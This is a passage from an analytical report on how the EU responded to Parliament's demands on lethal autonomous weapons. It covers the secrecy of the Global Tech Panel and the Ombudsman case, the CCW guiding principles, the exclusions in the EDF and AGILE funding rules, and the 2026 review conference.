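On 12 September 2018, the day after Mogherini mentioned the panel in Parliament, the news site EUobserver asked the EEAS for all documents about it, including notes, emails and minutes. The EEAS replied that there were no minutes or reports, because the panel met in private. But Fletcher said that after each meeting Mogherini sent the members "one and a half page or so summarising our conclusions and who's doing what", as Teffer reported in *Mogherini's tech experts talk more freely in secret*. EUobserver asked again, this time for all written records whatever their name, and on 31 October the EEAS released parts of two invitations and two follow-up letters.

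He then complained to the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. She opened case 1959/2018/MIG in November 2018, and her staff read the unredacted letters. They confirmed that no minutes existed, so the EEAS's first reply was correct. But it was not very helpful, because an EEAS official had attended the meetings and put the substance of the discussions into the follow-up letters. The European Ombudsman (2019) therefore treated these letters as the account of what was discussed.

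Under rules it adopted in 2016, the European Commission has to keep records of its expert groups' meetings. The EEAS gave two reasons why these rules did not apply to the panel. It told O'Reilly that the panel was an informal advisory body that the High Representative had convened personally, and so was not a Commission expert group. A spokeswoman also told Teffer that the panel did not aim to produce policy papers or contribute directly to EU laws or policy initiatives.

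The first reason is the stronger one, although Mogherini's letterhead also gave her title as Vice-President of the Commission. The second is hard to reconcile with her October letter, in which she asked for help with the security section of the AI strategy. The EEAS had announced in September that the panel would contribute to that strategy, and the journalist cited a similar statement in his complaint. O'Reilly said she understood his concerns about the lack of minutes but did not ask the EEAS to start keeping them. She focused on how much of the letters it should release.

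Fletcher thought that privacy made the discussions better. If an employee of DeepMind or Microsoft knew that everything was on the record, he told Teffer, "everyone would then give their corporate view". This is a good argument against publishing who said what, but a less convincing one against publishing any summary. The panel met under Chatham House rules, which allow participants to repeat what they have heard as long as they do not identify the speaker. The panel could have published an unattributed list of conclusions under these rules, although outsiders might have guessed whose views they were because the group had only 14 people.

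In July 2019 O'Reilly proposed a compromise. She accepted that the EEAS could withhold the members' personal views, sensitive points it had yet to raise with governments outside the EU, and some passages on defence. But she said no EU institution could promise "unconditional confidentiality", because the public has a legal right of access to EU documents. She also found that the EEAS had blacked out passages containing only Mogherini's own opinions. The EEAS agreed to release more of the text, and O'Reilly closed the case on 18 November 2019, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1959/2018/MIG* (2019).

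The EEAS continued to withhold text about "suggested inputs to, or outputs from" the discussions, arguing that readers might associate members with positions their companies did not share. Any recommendation on autonomous weapons would probably have been in the withheld text. In *Contested views?*, Badell and Schmitt (2022) traced European positions on the weapons through documents and seven interviews. They concluded that it was still unknown what the panel had advised and whether Mogherini or Borrell had taken the advice into account.

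The full letters may have contained little about the 2018 discussions that was not already public. O'Reilly, whose staff had seen them, wrote that the EEAS's website "reliably describes the content of the discussions". The website's report of the September meeting mentions further reflection on autonomous weapons but no proposal. But all four letters date from 2018, so they cannot show what the members advised in 2019, when they discussed autonomous weapons more often.

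### The request for different members

In autumn 2018 five members of the European Parliament wrote to Mogherini about autonomous weapons. Bütikofer, Gomes and Castaldo, who had all spoken in the September debate, signed the letter with Bodil Valero, a Green, and Norica Nicolai, a Liberal. They reminded her of Parliament's vote for talks on a ban, and asked her to add more academics to the panel, as well as a representative of an organisation belonging to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Teffer saw the request as indirect criticism of the panel's composition.

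Fletcher did not think that companies dominated the panel. He said the "non-corporates" had "a pretty strong voice" and that he did not feel "drowned out at all". He was well placed to know, but without minutes nobody outside the panel could check. The article he wrote with Siilasmaa, the chairman of Nokia, suggests that members from business were not necessarily against a treaty.

Yet the five had asked for more than a fair hearing for the existing members. A campaigner who had followed the Geneva talks would have known which governments objected to which wording, and could have told the technology leaders where their advice would be useful. However, company executives might have spoken less freely in front of an organisation publicly campaigning for a ban.

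Mogherini does not seem to have replied to the five in public, and she did not make the changes they wanted. The EEAS listed the same 14 members after Borrell's meeting in 2021 as it had in September 2018.

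## How did Mogherini and the EEAS respond to Parliament's demands?

Parliament had demanded a common EU position on autonomous weapons by November 2018, but the EU did not have one by then, and Mogherini did not call for a treaty banning them. She and the EEAS continued to back the Geneva talks, where governments agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. Parliament got more of what it wanted on defence funding, because it helped write the law. Since 2021, that law has barred the European Defence Fund (EDF), the EU programme for defence research and development, from funding some autonomous weapons. There was still no treaty in November 2026, when Russia and the United States prevented the CCW states from opening negotiations on one.

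### The November deadline

The CCW states met in Geneva from 21 to 23 November 2018, and the EU went into the meeting without a common position. Parliament had addressed its demand to the national governments as well as to Mogherini, so they shared responsibility for the failure. But she could have put a modest draft to the ministers, and she does not appear to have done so. Even a refusal would have shown Parliament which governments were blocking a common position.

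The meeting did little to speed up the talks. The European Science-Media Hub noted that the GGE got seven days for 2019, compared with ten in 2018.

Parliament had also asked the EU to speak with one voice, and to some extent it already did. The position Mogherini described to Parliament in September 2018 was firmer than the joint statement of November 2017, but it came before the resolution, so Parliament's vote cannot explain the change. The Global Tech Panel gave Mogherini some of the outside advice Parliament wanted, although the panel included no campaigners.

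Members had also pressed her before the debate. Parltrack's *Written questions of Jan Philipp Albrecht* lists a question to the High Representative about the EU's position on LAWS. Albrecht, a German Green, left Parliament in the summer of 2018, so he must have asked it before the September resolution.

### The speech to the European Defence Agency

On 29 November, six days after the Geneva meeting ended, Mogherini spoke at the annual conference of the European Defence Agency, which she headed as part of her job. The agency helps governments develop military equipment together. Defense News reported an audience of about 400 that included officers, officials and arms manufacturers.

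In *Speech by High Representative/Vice-President Federica Mogherini at the Annual Conference*, Mogherini (2018) said the EU was trying to build consensus on "what should and should not be allowed" in autonomous weapons. She thought the EU could fill a gap by promoting new global rules. This sounds closer to support for regulation than anything she had told Parliament in September.

She also returned to her comparison with the nuclear scientists, this time saying that they had started the campaign to ban nuclear weapons and that peaceful research did not contradict strict rules against proliferation. But she did not ask for a treaty or a ban on autonomous weapons, and she did not mention Parliament's resolution.

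Mogherini spent much of the rest of the speech on investment. She said almost half of the world's private investment in AI start-ups was in China, while European governments were spending less and less on defence research. She said Europe must not be less innovative than other powers. The EU's latest plan for military capabilities therefore listed AI, robotics and automated systems among the fields needing investment. Jorge Domecq, the agency's chief executive, told the same conference that autonomous applications were "already crucial capabilities".

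A government can fund military AI and still refuse to build one kind of weapon with it, and Parliament had not objected to military AI as such. But Mogherini's speech was more developed on investment than on limits on weapons. She could point to a plan, a fund and a joint review of national budgets for investment, while the only limit she had was the principle that humans must stay in control of lethal force, with no definition or deadline. She praised the EDF without mentioning that Parliament wanted to restrict what the fund could pay for, even though Parliament was still considering the law to establish it.

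### Was a ban realistic?

On 10 October 2018, four weeks after the vote, a panel of defence and AI specialists told members that the international ban Parliament wanted was not feasible, according to EUobserver's *AI experts tell MEPs ban on 'killer robots' is unrealistic*. "I don't think bans work," said Wendy Anderson, a panellist and former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

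Campaigners often answer this objection with the example of blinding lasers. The CCW states prohibited these in 1995, before any army had brought them into general use, and the United States, Russia and China joined the protocol. So a ban can work, even one negotiated in a forum that decides by consensus. The example may not apply well to autonomous weapons, though. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, since they could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomy is useful in many kinds of weapon, and a state that gave it up could fear losing a war to one that had not.

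Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), took a position between the two. He told the European Science-Media Hub that he and some other experts found it more useful to ask how much human control was acceptable than to argue about levels of autonomy. A SIPRI report had listed 381 military systems with some autonomous capability. A few of them, mostly defensive, could already find and attack targets themselves, generally under human supervision, when an incoming threat left people too little time to react. A ban on autonomy as such would have applied to these existing systems.

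Boulanin's approach resembles Mogherini's, but it does not tell us whether the result should be binding.

### The eleven guiding principles

The GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles in August 2019, and the CCW states endorsed them that November. Ten came from the group's list from the year before. Under these, humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Armed forces should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. States should review the legality of new weapons, reduce risks while designing and testing them, and guard against hacking and theft by terrorists. They should also consider whether the technology could help armies obey the law.

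Three of the ten are mainly about the debate itself: nobody should describe the weapons as if they were human, the talks should not hold back civilian technology, and the CCW is the right place for them.

Under the principle added in 2019, interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of the weapons is lawful, but it may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. Of the eleven principles, this one comes closest to a standard of human control, but it allows almost any arrangement. With the drone that patrols for tanks, the engineers interacted with the weapon when they trained its software, and the commander did so when choosing the area and the hours. The principle therefore does not require human control during deployment, as Parliament wanted.

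The principles are not a treaty that states sign or ratify, and the group affirmed them without prejudging the outcome of later talks. A government that ignored one would be acting illegally only if it also broke an existing law. This is presumably why opponents of new law could accept them.

The principles suited the EU because they largely matched its 2017 statement. Mogherini's successor focused on them in his account of the talks. Borrell (2020), in *Answer given by High Representative/Vice-President Borrell on behalf of the European Commission*, told a member of Parliament that the group was working out how to put the principles into practice, and hoped to present a framework paper by 2021. He defended the CCW as the relevant forum because it brought together diplomatic, legal and military expertise. He did not mention a ban, a treaty or a common position.

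Governments failed to agree on any such framework at the CCW's review conference in December 2021. They merely extended the talks.

### EU defence money

Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018) sets out the demand that succeeded best, which was that no money from the EDF should go into researching or developing the weapons. Earlier, in March 2018, Parliament had tried to exclude autonomous weapons from the EDF's forerunner, a €500 million defence industry programme. Critics complained that the negotiators then dropped the exclusion. They were largely right, because the final law excluded only products that international law already prohibited. Its preamble did mention weapons that carry out lethal strikes without meaningful human control, but made their eligibility depend on how international law developed. The programme could therefore in principle fund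 them as long as governments in Geneva agreed on nothing. Parliament approved this weaker text in July 2018, two months before it demanded a ban.

The checks on applications were also limited. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the defence industry, confirmed in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2020) that the programme had no ethics review. Independent experts helped to assess proposals, and a committee of EU officials verified that the proposals respected humanitarian law. The committee could have rejected a weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians, but it had no rule against autonomy as such.

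Parliament and the Council had largely agreed on the EDF's stronger rule by 2019, and it became law in April 2021. The same wording has since appeared in AGILE, a smaller programme for 2027 that gives quick grants to small companies developing new military technology.

| Programme | Budget | Autonomous weapons it may not fund | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence industry programme (2019–2020) | €500 million | Only those that international law already prohibits | None |
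| EDF (2021–2027) | €7.3 billion | Those without the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets, in strikes against humans | Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures |
| AGILE, governments' draft (May 2026) | €115 million | Those outside a responsible chain of human command and control, or that nobody could use lawfully | None |
| AGILE, final law (October 2026) | €115 million | The same as the EDF | The same as the EDF |

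The EDF rule has several gaps. It requires only the "possibility" of meaningful human control, so a company could argue that a drone with a recall button qualifies even if nobody is likely to press it. Lawmakers also did not define "meaningful". The rule covers strikes against humans, so it may not cover a drone that attacks tanks, even though tanks usually have people inside. The exception for defensive countermeasures makes sense for systems that shoot down missiles, but a manufacturer can describe many weapons as defensive. The rule also applies only to EU money, so France or Germany can still pay for an excluded weapon from its national budget.

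Even so, the rule is binding, and officials have to follow it when they assess funding applications. Parliament could obtain it because the EU bases its defence funds on the treaty's articles on industry and research, not those on foreign policy. This gave Parliament an equal say with the governments, which could decide by majority, so neither France nor Italy could have blocked the rule alone. The credit belongs to the lawmakers, since neither the High Representative nor the EEAS votes on such laws. When Borrell set out the EU's position in 2020, the draft EDF rule was the only item that went beyond existing international law.

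AGILE shows how much the wording matters. The Commission's proposal of March 2026 ruled out only products prohibited by international law. Agence Europe's *EU Member States adopt EU Council mandate to negotiate with European Parliament* reported that the governments then added a clause on lethal autonomous systems to their negotiating position. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the clause excluded systems operating "outside a responsible chain of human command and control", a phrase from the guiding principles. The clause would probably have excluded almost nothing, because armies send out patrolling drones on somebody's orders. In other respects the draft was stricter than the EDF rule, since it was not limited to strikes against humans and had no defensive exception.

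By July the EDF wording had replaced the governments' clause, as the compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows. Parliament probably obtained the change, since it came during negotiations with Parliament and restored language that members had won before. Members approved AGILE on 6 October by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). The same day Greens/EFA announced that the programme would not fund lethal autonomous weapons. The governments formally adopted the programme within a week of the vote, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches €115m bid to fast-track defence innovation by smaller firms* (2026).

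It is unclear how strictly the Commission will enforce the exclusion. Under the preamble, its check should not unduly burden applicants or delay the programme. The Commission may award a grant based on a company's own declaration of eligibility, but it can pay only after a full evaluation.

### Parliament asks again

On 20 January 2021 Parliament repeated its demand, this time calling for an EU strategy to prohibit LAWS, in a report on AI by Gilles Lebreton, a French member. Parliament insisted that a human exercising "meaningful control and judgement" must always make the decision to select and attack a target. The report passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. That was 53% of the members who took part, a far smaller majority than in 2018, although Janes, a defence publication, described the vote as overwhelming. The report also dealt with other uses of AI, so the smaller majority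 does not necessarily mean that members had turned against a ban.

A strategy was a smaller request than a common position with a two-month deadline. It still depended on the same governments.

### The review conference of November 2026

In 2023 the CCW states gave the GGE a new mandate to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This mandate is very close to Mogherini's 2018 proposal to settle the substance before deciding on the instrument, so the three years that followed are a reasonable test of her argument.

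The group produced a draft, but in September 2026 it adopted a report that the United States and Russia had heavily watered down, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold, who followed the talks in Geneva, clearly sympathises with the supporters of a treaty, but he describes the sequence of texts in detail.

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. A clear majority nevertheless supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states would have accepted a deadline of one year. By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on. A weaker version on Friday would mainly have spelled out existing law, adding new rules "where appropriate".

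At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the majority offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer committed anyone to a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, the draft contained neither. The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and left open what it would contain and whether it would be binding.

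Mogherini had hoped that agreement on the substance would lead to agreement on the instrument. It did not, even though support for binding rules had grown a great deal. Greens/EFA counted 26 governments demanding a ban in September 2018. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument at the midpoint of the 2026 conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a binding instrument could regulate some weapons without banning them. That may be partly why more governments could support one, and it counts in favour of her method, since years of discussing the details gave them something other than a total ban to agree on.

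But better definitions would hardly have satisfied a delegation that rejected the word "negotiate". The consensus rule probably mattered more than the order in which governments took up the questions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, blamed that rule for what he called an "empty agreement", which sounds much like the empty instrument Mogherini had hoped to avoid.

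The EU's own lawmakers had meanwhile worked in the opposite order, adopting a binding rule on funding without first defining meaningful human control. They then used the rule again in AGILE. This left the sort of vagueness that Mogherini had worried about, since it remains unclear whether the EDF could fund the tank-hunting drone. But the lawmakers needed only a majority, and no government outside the EU could stop them.

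Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue rules outside the CCW. Doing so would test Mogherini's other objection, that a treaty without the most relevant powers would achieve little.
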